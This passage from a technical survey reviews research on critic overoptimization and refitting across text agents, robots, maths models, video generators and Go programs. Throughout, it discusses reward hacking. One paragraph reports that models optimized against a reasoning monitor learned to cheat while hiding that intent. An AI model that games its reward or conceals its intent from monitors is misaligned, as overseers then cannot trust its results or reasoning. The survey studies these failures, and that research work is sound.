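Within each round, success rose and then levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the critic outside its training distribution. Success rose again when the next round began with a new critic. Refitting the critic may explain this recovery, but each new round also re-centres the KL penalty on the latest policy, which lets the policy move further. No run kept the first critic for all three rounds, so the results do not separate the two effects.

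### Rising scores and falling success

To study how a policy exploits its critic, Choudhury trained a critic on 10,000 rollouts and kept optimizing the policy against it. After about 400 training steps, task success began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the critic's average score on validation data kept rising.

This experiment measures overoptimization against a better gold score than the reward model Gao and colleagues used, because the game itself determines whether the agent put the heated mug in the cabinet. It also shows that training a critic on real outcomes does not prevent overoptimization against it during a round, because outcomes can correct the critic only when someone refits it.

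Choudhury names two possible causes of reward hacking, a policy that drifts too far and a critic trained on too few rollouts, and investigates the second by comparing 10,000 rollouts with 70,000. For 70,000 rollouts, the paper shows task success under two training losses, which performed about equally well, but doesn't show the corresponding critic scores. The experiment therefore shows that the policy exploited the critic trained on the smaller dataset, but not how much the larger dataset reduced that exploitation.

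The paper is also inconsistent about how many rollouts produced its main results. One passage gives 10,000 per round, but a later comparison attributes the same 73.9% success rate after round 1 to training with 70,000. The discrepancy doesn't change the success rates in the table, but it makes them hard to use as evidence about how many rollouts a critic needs.

Another run with 10,000 rollouts went wrong much earlier. The policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury attributes the drop to noise in the critic, which made the policy unlearn some of its initial good behaviour. Choudhury then mixed the critic's targets half and half with an estimate of how much each action improved the prospects of a separate reference policy, which solved about 65% of games. With the mixed targets, the policy improved steadily for 700 steps and reached 82%. The estimate used 70,000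 rollouts from the reference policy, so the benefit may have come largely from the extra data.

Choudhury also tested whether disagreement among critics could signal the start of exploitation without playing more games. Several critics, each trained on a different part of the data, scored the policy throughout training, but all their scores rose. Critics with similar training can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, much as successive self-rewarding models can make the same error. AgentPRM returns the policy from whichever round has the highest measured success on a validation set.

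### A robot critic that predicts the time remaining

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) refit a critic on measured outcomes from real robots that folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. Its method, RECAP, trains a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to arm movements. The policy first learns from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations across many tasks and robots. Further training on demonstrations of one task then produces the base policy for that task.

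The critic predicts how many steps remain until success. Every step has a reward of −1, a successful ending adds 0, and a failed one adds a large penalty, so a situation 1,000 steps from success has a value of −1,000. The researchers then rescale each task's values to between −1 and 0. The critic is trained on Monte Carlo returns, calculated from what happened in each recorded attempt. It is a separate network with a 670-million-parameter language-model backbone, and it predicts a probability for each of 201 ranges of value.

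RECAP then measures the advantage of each recorded action, which is how much better things went than the critic expected. The calculation covers the next 50 steps:

advantage = rewards over 50 steps + value after 50 steps − value now.

If the value rises from −1,000 to −900 over 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the value stays at −1,000, the advantage is −50.

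This formula uses the critic's estimates twice, so the critic's errors can still affect RECAP's improvement step. If the critic overrates the later situation by 100 steps, an action that achieved nothing also gets an advantage of 50. But the next critic learns from the measured returns, so that mistake does not become one of its targets.

### Imitating actions with advantage labels

Each action whose advantage exceeds a threshold gets the text label "Advantage: positive", and the others get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains by imitation on all the actions, with the label as an extra input, and always receives the positive label at run time. This way, it learns from bad attempts without copying them. The robot does not need the critic at run time because the improved behaviour is in the policy's weights.

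If the policy imitated the positively labeled actions exactly, this would be a form of quantilization. When 40% of the recorded actions in a situation have positive labels, no action can become more than 2.5 times as likely as it was in the data. At 10%, the limit is 10 times. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of each round's rollouts were positive, but used about 10% for T-shirts and shorts because they wanted faster folding. These percentages are averages over a whole task, so the limit can be looser in particular situations. They could also strengthen the label's effect at run time, but strong settings sometimes produced overly aggressive movements.

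A binary label also limits the influence of a single large error, because an action the critic greatly overrates gets the same label as one it scores just above the threshold.

Human corrections add information that does not depend on the critic. In some attempts, an expert operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover. RECAP labels these corrections positive regardless of the critic's estimate. According to Physical Intelligence, corrections work well for obvious mistakes but depend on a person taking over at the right moment and acting well, so the robot learns finer details, such as speed, from its own attempts.

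### Which data and which weights carry over

In each round, RECAP trains the critic and policy on the task's original demonstrations, every earlier rollout, the new rollouts and any corrections. Both networks restart from their pretrained checkpoints each time. Amin and colleagues found that restarting avoided drift, though they think continuing from the latest weights might also work.

As in *Beyond Human Data*, earlier selection still affects later rounds through the data. A mistake in one round's labels can influence the next policy by changing which rollouts are collected, but a critic trained on the outcomes of those rollouts then relabels them.

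Pooling also has a drawback. The critic estimates the average return across all the policies that contributed data, so it can underestimate the latest one. Suppose the older policies recovered from a badly creased shirt in half of their attempts and the latest policy recovers in 90%. If half the pooled attempts come from the latest policy, the critic learns a success rate of 70%, which is accurate for the mixture but too low for the latest policy.

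AgentPRM and RECAP both refit on measured outcomes, but they give the policy different opportunities to exploit the critic.

| Feature | AgentPRM | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that train the critic | Those of the latest policy | All rounds, plus demonstrations |
| Actions scored while the policy trains | New responses that the game never carries out | Recorded actions with known results |
| Starting point of each round's policy | The previous round's policy | The pretrained checkpoint |

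### Gains on the robots

Amin and colleagues measured two rounds on two tasks. They report success rates and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | New attempts per round | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 without corrections | Success above 90% | Throughput 50% higher than at the start |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections, 360 with them | Success higher, throughput lower | Success higher again, throughput about doubled |

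On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled the base policy's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate. The espresso result came after a single round. The final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry.

Results also depended on how the critic was used. For folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues applied PPO and a method that imitates recorded actions, weighted by their advantage, to the same robot data. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the base policy. PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each policy change. Like RECAP, the weighted method stays close to recorded actions, so this closeness cannot fully explain RECAP's lead.

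In *π*0.6*, a later conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) also trained on only demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts. Performance on T-shirts and shorts got worse, which suggests that the robot's attempts added something that the human examples did not.

### No test of critic exploitation

Neither version of the RECAP paper tests whether the policy exploits its critic. Amin and colleagues show the critic's predictions for a few example episodes and say the critic correctly identifies mistakes. They do not compare predicted with measured returns across rounds, or freeze the critic in any run while the policy continues to improve.

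Success, as judged by people, rose over the two rounds, which rules out severe overoptimization on these tasks in that period. The gap between the critic's scores and real performance could still have been growing. Throughput on the box task fell in the first round, but Amin and colleagues say this long task needed more data, and they report nothing that links the fall to critic error.

Before each refit, the researchers could run the old critic on the new policy's attempts and check whether the advances it predicted led to faster or more frequent success. This basic check would need no extra robot time. If the predictions became steadily more optimistic relative to the results, the policy would probably be exploiting the critic's errors.

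### Situations that the rollouts miss

ALFWorld has 3,257 training games, so 10,000 rollouts are about three per game, and 70,000 are about 21. In AgentPRM, a situation includes everything the agent has done and observed so far, so two attempts that differ in one early action never share a later situation. Many targets are therefore based on a single attempt, and a sensible search step gets a target of 0 if that attempt later fails for an unrelated reason.

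Choudhury trained critics to compare actions taken in the same situation. Situations that came up only once could not be used, which left a much smaller dataset. These critics did no better than one trained on average outcomes, even though comparing actions should have been an easier task.

The policy may also never try the behaviour that would succeed. Choudhury kept the first critic and base policy unchanged but drew half of the training situations from games played by an expert, and peak success in the first round rose from 73.9% to 82%. Prompting the agent to consider different strategies during training raised it to 84%. The critic could evidently support better play than the ordinary run had found, so coverage limited the policy more than critic error did in this case.

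RECAP depends on the policy's randomness and on human corrections to discover new behaviour, which Amin and colleagues consider a weakness. Rare failures are also easy to miss when there are few attempts. A failure that happens once in a thousand attempts has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300.

### Success checks with gaps

A text game can check exactly whether the mug is in the cabinet. The robots' success labels came from people who judged several aspects of each attempt, such as the quality of the fold and its position on the table. The researchers combined these judgements into a single yes or no.

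The critic cannot learn to detect a flaw that the success check ignores, however often Amin and colleagues refit it. In one test, they counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. They started each attempt from a position in which the base policy often got this wrong. After two rounds with the stricter check, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text says that the robot learned this without corrections, but the 2025 appendix lists correction episodes for the same test, so human help may have contributed to the result.

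Rewarding speed can make a lenient check more harmful. If folding a shirt with the collar down saves ten seconds and the raters accept it, the measured return is higher, and an accurate critic will score it higher. RECAP also labels all operator corrections positive, so the policy learns to imitate the operator's mistakes too.

### The cost of another round

If every box attempt used its full 600-second limit, the 960 attempts in one round would take 160 hours of robot time, or about 53 hours on each of three robots. People also have to reset the scene, label the results and supply the corrections. Amin and colleagues report in the conference version that each round of training took about 200 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, and that individual runs ranged from 20 to 520 hours.

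Monte Carlo targets contribute to this cost because measuring a new policy's returns requires running it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a bootstrapped critic could in principle do better, but they chose Monte Carlo because it was simple and highly reliable.

Choudhury tried to use fewer rollouts with InversePRM, a variant that needs no success labels. Its critic learns to distinguish an expert's actions from those of all earlier policies. With 10,000 expert demonstrations, the policy solved 82.8% of games after one round, compared with 73.9% for AgentPRM. After two rounds, it led by only one game, 86.6% to 85.8%. The variant brings back one feature of bootstrapping, because its training loss depends on the critic's own estimate for the next action.

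## Refitting the critic during training instead of between rounds

AgentPRM and RECAP refit the critic only after a round ends, when the policy may already be exploiting it. Refitting during training avoids this problem, but the developer then has to decide how far to let the policy move between refits.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for the benefit of refitting leaves out the cost of labels and assumes that every refit fully restores the critic, so it implies refitting as often as possible. These simplifications matter least when a program can check every answer.

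### A critic updated on every batch

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method for maths and coding problems that updates its critic at every training step. The critic scores each token (a word or part of a word) instead of only the finished answer, and Cui and colleagues expected the policy to overoptimize against any such critic that stayed fixed. Labelling individual steps to update the critic would require either human annotators or about ten times as many sampled answers, so PRIME uses only a check of the final answer.

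The policy and the critic start as copies of the same fine-tuned model. In each iteration, the policy writes several answers to each problem in a batch, and a verifier labels every answer right or wrong. The critic trains on those labels, and the policy trains on a combination of the labels and the critic's scores. The critic's newest training labels therefore always describe the current policy's answers.

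The critic scores an answer y by

r(y) = β log [π_critic(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π_critic(y) is the probability that the critic network gives the answer, π_ref(y) is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β sets the scale. Training raises r for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, and PRIME uses these terms as the step scores. *CREAM* scored answers with a similar ratio, but its labels came from the model's own preferences instead of a verifier.

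Cui and colleagues report that their method was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning on the final marks alone, with a 6.9% improvement over it on hard maths problems. They conclude from their analysis that updating the critic during training was key to this success. The two figures cannot confirm that, because the comparison run had no step critic, so they combine the benefit of scoring each step with the benefit of updating the critic during training.

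A later comparison found smaller and less consistent gains. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran PRIME on four models alongside their own critic, IPVRM, which they also update during training. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning (%) | Verifier's marks alone (%) | PRIME (%) | Marks and IPVRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
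| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

PRIME did slightly better than the verifier alone on the Qwen models and slightly worse on the Llama models. Evidently, a step critic can get fresh, correct labels on every batch without improving on the verifier alone.

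Gao, Chen and colleagues blame how the critic learns from those labels. The verifier's mark constrains only the sum of the token scores. If a correct answer has two steps, scores of 1 and 1 fit the mark as well as scores of 3 and −1, although the second pair penalizes a step that may have been fine. IPVRM instead learns to predict, from every point in an answer, whether the answer will be correct. On a test of finding errors in written reasoning, this raised the smallest Qwen critic's score from 25.4 to 39.1 out of 100.

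IPVRM's target changes with the policy, just as the target for a value function does in Hex, because a partial solution has a higher value under a policy that is better at finishing it. This is a reason to refit even when the answers look the same as before.

Continuous refitting can also leave the critic with lopsided data. Suppose the policy now solves a problem in eight attempts out of ten. Most of the new labels are then "correct", and the critic could fit them fairly well by marking every answer correct. In this case, IPVRM weights each correct answer by 0.2 and each wrong one by 0.8, so both groups contribute a total of 1.6.

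PRIME also needs a right-or-wrong label for each answer, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out. The critic in that paper learns from pairs of attempts at the same task and measures its log ratios against the latest policy instead of a fixed reference model.

### How quickly a video generator leaves its critic behind

Video has no such answer key, and a critic for it can fail much faster. *CORE* (Su, Han et al., 2026) studied Wan2.1, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters that turns random noise into a video over many small steps. Like the image generators that Chen and Pan studied, it works on latents. The critic scores partly finished latents, which saves the compute needed to decode them into pictures. Scoring latents also makes the critic easier to exploit, because the generator can raise its score by making tiny changes to continuous numbers,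 whereas a language model has to change whole tokens.

With a frozen critic and no safeguards, the score came close to its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, showed grid-like patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100.

Su and colleagues then added an anchor, which keeps training the generator on real videos at the same time. This slowed the damage, but over 1,000 updates the share of videos with substantial movement still fell from 68% to 28%, while the critic's average score rose from 0.64 to 0.74.

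Training against a fixed critic moved the generator's latents into an area where the critic had no training data and gave uniformly high scores. When real and generated latents were compared in the features that the critic uses for scoring, only 1.3% of a sample's nearest neighbours came from the other group, whereas about half would if the two groups were thoroughly mixed. The critic had already scored the original generator's latents above real ones, at 0.67 to 0.55, so some of the error was there from the start.

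### Ten critic updates for every generator update

Su and colleagues' remedy, CoRe, trains the critic for ten steps before each update of the generator, with a newly generated sample at every step. The labels come from VideoDPO, an existing collection of video pairs in which one video is preferred to the other. The critic learns from three kinds of latent for the same prompt, in two comparisons:

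- the preferred video should score higher than the less-preferred one;
- the preferred video should also score higher than the newly generated one.

If p, b and g are the scores of the preferred, less-preferred and generated latents, the critic minimizes

log(1 + e^(g − p)) + 0.5 × log(1 + e^(b − p)).

If the critic were trained only on the comparison against generated videos, it could learn to detect some harmless trace of the generator, and its scores would then reward looking real instead of looking good. Training it on the comparison between the two existing videos as well pushes the critic to keep measuring quality.

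CoRe refits the critic on newly generated videos without the new outside labels that people supply in iterated RLHF. It assumes instead that each generated video is worse than the preferred video for its prompt. This is reasonable while the generator is weak, but it would become wrong if the generator began to produce better videos than the preferred ones. The assumption also doesn't indicate which of two generated videos is better.

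The generator's objective changes too. It gives no extra reward for scoring higher than the matching preferred video, so the critic has no effect on the generator in 44% of updates. An earlier version used a fixed target score of 0.9. The refit critic scored both real and generated latents at about 0.55, so the generator could not reach the target and the critic pushed it towards higher scores at every update. CoRe also trains the generator to bring the features of its latents closer to those of the matching preferred videos.

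The next table compares checkpoints on VBench, a benchmark for video generators. The runs that refit the critic without CoRe's limits used the fixed target of 0.9 and did not match features.

| Training | Step | Videos with movement (%) | Image quality | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Frozen critic | 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Refit critic without limits, faster learning | 350 | 83.7 | 62.7 | 82.0 |
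| Same run | 450 | 16.7 | 57.6 | 71.9 |
| Refit critic without limits, slower learning | 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 83.6 |
| Same run | 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 73.4 |
| CoRe | 600 | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |

Refitting without the limits improved results at first, but the generator then collapsed to nearly motionless videos, and the average was worse than with the frozen critic. Frequent refits were not enough to keep the generator from exploiting the critic. When runs from the same starting point differed only in the generator's target, movement stayed at 69% with the matching video's score as the target, compared with 57% with a fixed score.

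CoRe's lead over the original generator is less secure than its lead over the runs that collapsed. An appendix lists two runs of the full method at step 600, and their scores average 81.0 and 81.4, no higher than the original generator's average. Su and colleagues also say that each variant trained the generator for only 100 more steps from the shared checkpoint, too few to rule out a later collapse like the one in the slower run without limits. The frozen-critic run in the table lost image quality but kept its movement, while the 1,000-update run did the reverse, so a single run doesn't reliably show how a generator will fail.

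### Reweighting the old comparisons

A developer who cannot afford new labels can reuse the old ones in different proportions. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tried this with language models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their refit gives each old comparison between answers A and B the weight

[π_now(A) / π_base(A)] × [π_now(B) / π_base(B)],

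where π_now is the current policy and π_base is the base policy that wrote the answers. If the household assistant now writes A four times as often as before and B twice as often, the comparison counts eight times. If it writes both half as often, the comparison counts a quarter as much.

Refitting the critic on its original comparisons achieves little if every comparison keeps its old weight. Reweighting can help when the critic is too simple to represent the raters' preferences exactly. Such a critic must make errors somewhere, and reweighting shifts them away from the answers the policy currently writes. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy problem and a critic with only four hidden units. When the policy was trained against the original critic, the true reward rose and then fell. With reweighted refits, it came close to its maximum in three stages.

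The method runs out of usable data as the new policy's behaviour diverges from the old policy's. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the critic's error is proportional to the largest weight, and a pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights. The household assistant's best-of-10 rounds show how fast the usable data shrinks. A standard measure of the information left in weighted data is the number of examples divided by the average squared weight. With exact distillation, the average squared weight of a pair is (n²/(2n − 1))², where n is the equivalent best-of-n from the base policy.

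| Rounds of best-of-10 | Equivalent n | Largest weight of a pair | Effective number of comparisons, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 361 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Less than 1 |

After two rounds, the refit would depend almost entirely on a handful of pairs that happened to contain two unusually high-scoring answers. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the weights would still be correct with unlimited data. But a real dataset may contain no examples of what the policy now writes, which would leave no relevant pairs to weight heavily.

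In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flattened extreme weights by raising each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 10,000 into about 1.009. Some differences remain because the raw ratios for long answers can be extremely large, but the refit is far from the correction derived in the theory.

The new method still worked better than leaving the critic unchanged. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. The new method beat them 71.4% of the time with two stages of training and 73.6% with three, averaged over three seeds. A competing method, which refit the critic on new answers with synthetic labels, averaged 57.1%, although its results varied widely between seeds.

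Most of the two-stage gain probably came from changing the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from reweighting the critic. After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues measure the penalty from the latest policy instead of the base policy, which lets the policy move further. In a separate single-seed test, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing the reference point while keeping the original critic raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%, so the reweighted critic added only about one of the nine points gained.

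In the same experiments, Ackermann and colleagues tested refit frequency directly by refitting the critic after every 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 training samples. The longest interval gave the best gold score, both at the end of training and at a given KL. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward model's scores, and they reset this network at every refit. They suspect that frequent refits did worse because the policy learns from poor predictions until the network catches up. They advise training until the policy converges on the current critic before refitting. That advice rests on one run per setting and may not carry over to PRIME, which never restarts its critic.

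### Errors that move when the critic improves

Even a critic that is refitted as the policy changes may end up sharing the policy's mistakes. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that refits often stabilize blind spots instead of removing them. A critic reduces many aspects of quality to one score, so it gives the same score to some answers that differ in quality, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake. Training then pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. A refit may teach the critic to tell those two apart, but the policy then trains against the new critic and can learn to produce the easier answer from another pair that still gets equal scores.

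Suppose the household assistant starts recommending cleaning products that don't exist. Raters mark down the obvious fakes, and the next critic also scores them low. An assistant that invents more plausible names can still score well with both. The gap between proxy and gold scores would then shrink while the advice stayed bad.

The closest evidence that Wang and colleagues cite in their survey is a coding experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a monitor detected cheating by reading the model's written reasoning. When training also optimized against the monitor, models learned to cheat without revealing the intention in their reasoning. This shows that optimization can make an error harder to see. But the survey does not describe any refit of the monitor or measure how often refits end in shared blind spots. It also cites experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which refits on fresh labels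 reduced overoptimization.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, provides a more direct test. Its method, Dynalize, adds written rules while the policy trains and leaves the reward model's weights unchanged. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time, such as a rule against asking several questions at once. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each violation lowers the answer's score by 0.5 points. Dynalize removes penalties that no longer apply to any sampled answer.

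Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing short stories. On both tasks, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score, while results on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

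| Task (benchmark scale) | Training | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1–6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling (1–6) | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories (0–100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories (0–100) | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The same language model wrote the penalties and scored the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other models rated the counselling conversations as a check, and their ratings showed gaps at least as large.

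Baldo and colleagues then used the faults to retrain the counselling reward model. They paired about 15,000 answers that triggered at least one penalty with better answers to the same prompts, added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so, and started a new training run. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Most of the faults in the new run differed from the old ones, and adding Dynalize's penalties still improved the results.

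Ordinary validation would not have predicted either failure. The old reward model ranked 78.5% of test pairs correctly and the new one 78.6%.

This supports the claim that errors move when the critic improves, but only for a single refit before a new run, not for repeated refitting during training. The labels were also weaker than fresh human ratings. An answer counted as the better one in a pair only if it triggered no penalties and the original reward model scored it in the top quarter. Any of that model's errors not yet on the list could therefore pass into the new one.

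The new faults were not hidden either, since a language model found them by reading the answers. Wang and colleagues are most concerned with errors that neither the policy's answers nor its judges reveal, and Dynalize could not have found an error of that kind. It can add a penalty only after a habit has appeared in answers to at least two of the 16 prompts it samples, and only if the model reading those answers identifies the habit as a fault.

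## Self-play Go programs and the errors that many rounds leave behind

The rules of the board game Go determine who won, so no person has to check a program's output for faults. A Go program can play itself millions of times and keep refitting its critic on the results. This makes Go a good place to look for errors that survive many rounds of refitting on correct labels.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, the clearest working example of an improve-and-distill loop. AlphaGo Zero is a form of Expert Iteration without a demonstrator. Its neural network starts with random weights and learns only from games against itself.

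### Search, imitation and real results

The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move, and a value v that ranges from −1 (the player to move will certainly lose) to +1 (a certain win). It therefore serves as both policy and critic.

Before every move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where p is the probability the network assigns to the move and N is the number of earlier visits, so it favours moves with a high p that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, which is added to the average for each move along the path. After all the simulations, the search assigns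 each move a probability π according to how many of them passed through it.

At the end of the game, the program scores the board by the rules and labels every position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training minimizes

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves a, and θ stands for the network's weights.

The first term refits the critic. If v is 0.6, meaning an 80% chance of winning, the term is 2.56 if the player loses and 0.16 if the player wins. Over many similar positions, the term's average is smallest when v equals the average result, so if players win 60% of the time, v moves towards 0.2.

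The second term is the distillation step. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 70% and 30% but the network gives them 20% and 60%, this term is 1.28. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network's probabilities match the search's exactly. The third term penalizes large weights to reduce overfitting.

AlphaZero extended the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) uses the same squared-error and imitation terms and sets z = 0 for a draw.

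AlphaGo Zero's first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. The program improved smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had suggested, and beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning 75% of games. Even at the end of training, search, which served as the improvement step, played far better than the network trained to imitate it.

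### Which errors the results correct

If the network overrates a position for Black, the search steers Black towards it. Black then loses more often than the network predicted, and the next refit lowers the network's estimate of the position. As in AgentPRM, the value targets are Monte Carlo returns.

The score is exact, but the result also depends on how both players continue. In self-play, both use the same network. If it rates a vulnerable group of stones as safe, the opponent is unlikely to attack it, so the group usually survives and the result seems to confirm the error. The critic can then predict self-play games accurately while being badly wrong about games against a different opponent. In the error bounds, its average error is small on self-play positions, but the concentrability coefficient for another opponent's games may be enormous.

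A strong program can also be slow to learn things that people find easy. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can cross the whole board. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

### An opponent trained to find the errors

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such errors in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play in the same way as AlphaZero, and its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computation on a single V100 data-centre GPU.

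The attacker also trains by repeated improvement and distillation, but it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its search takes the opponent's replies from KataGo's network instead of the attacker's. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network but did not use its weights. A randomly initialized attacker would lose every game to the full program, so training began against an early version of KataGo playing without search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, it faced a later version or one that searched more.

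The first attacker, trained for 20.4 GPU-days, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second attacker for 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimate is about 14% of KataGo's training compute.

The table gives the second attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule. A visit is one step of the search, so more visits mean a deeper search. The attacker always used 600 visits.

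| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so it isn't winning through general skill.

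In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, which an amateur would do without difficulty, but it usually plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring.

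For most of such a game, KataGo's network predicts a win with more than 99% probability, often until one move before the capture. A 99% chance of winning corresponds to v = 0.98, so the squared error when KataGo loses is 3.92, close to the maximum of 4. But if only one training position in a million were like this, these positions would add about 0.000004 to the average training loss, which is too little to notice when monitoring that average.

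Deeper search helps only slowly, probably because Q averages the network's evaluations, and averaging doesn't remove an error they all share. The search has to get close to the capture before the rules of Go contradict the network's evaluations.

The weakness also lasted through much of KataGo's training. In games without search, the attacker that beat the final network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through, but not against a much earlier one. Attacks that worked on the earliest version mostly failed on the later two, so training had evidently removed some weaknesses but not this one. The attacker had practised against older versions, though, so this comparison is only rough evidence of when the error began.

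Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness was not an accident of a single training run. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and used it to win more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network, even without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. KataGo's labelling method had not changed, so the critic had mainly lacked games from these positions.

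However, the repair covered little beyond those positions. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. Each row below pairs a network with a ring attacker trained against it. The compute shares come from the same paper, which gives a higher estimate of KataGo's original training compute than the earlier one.

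| Network | Attacker's compute, as a share of the network's (%) | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits (%) | Attacker's wins with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 10 | 97 | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13 | 47 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13 | 65 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9 | 75 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 26 | 59 | 42% at 65,536 |

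The attackers used against KataGo from 2023 to 2024 had different amounts and kinds of training, so their rising win rates do not mean that KataGo's defences got worse. The May 2024 attacker was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not use a ring. It induced the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules then forbade the obvious recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, a setting at which the network still plays at a superhuman level.

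KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the December ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the stone-giving attack no longer worked. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days, after which it reached the 75% win rate in the table. This extra training used about 0.7% as much compute as training the network it beat.

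The nine-round defence was more systematic. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped, much as pooling old comparisons helped Wolf and colleagues' reward models. It was still vulnerable to the ninth attacker, which trained against it last. It had also lost some strength in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

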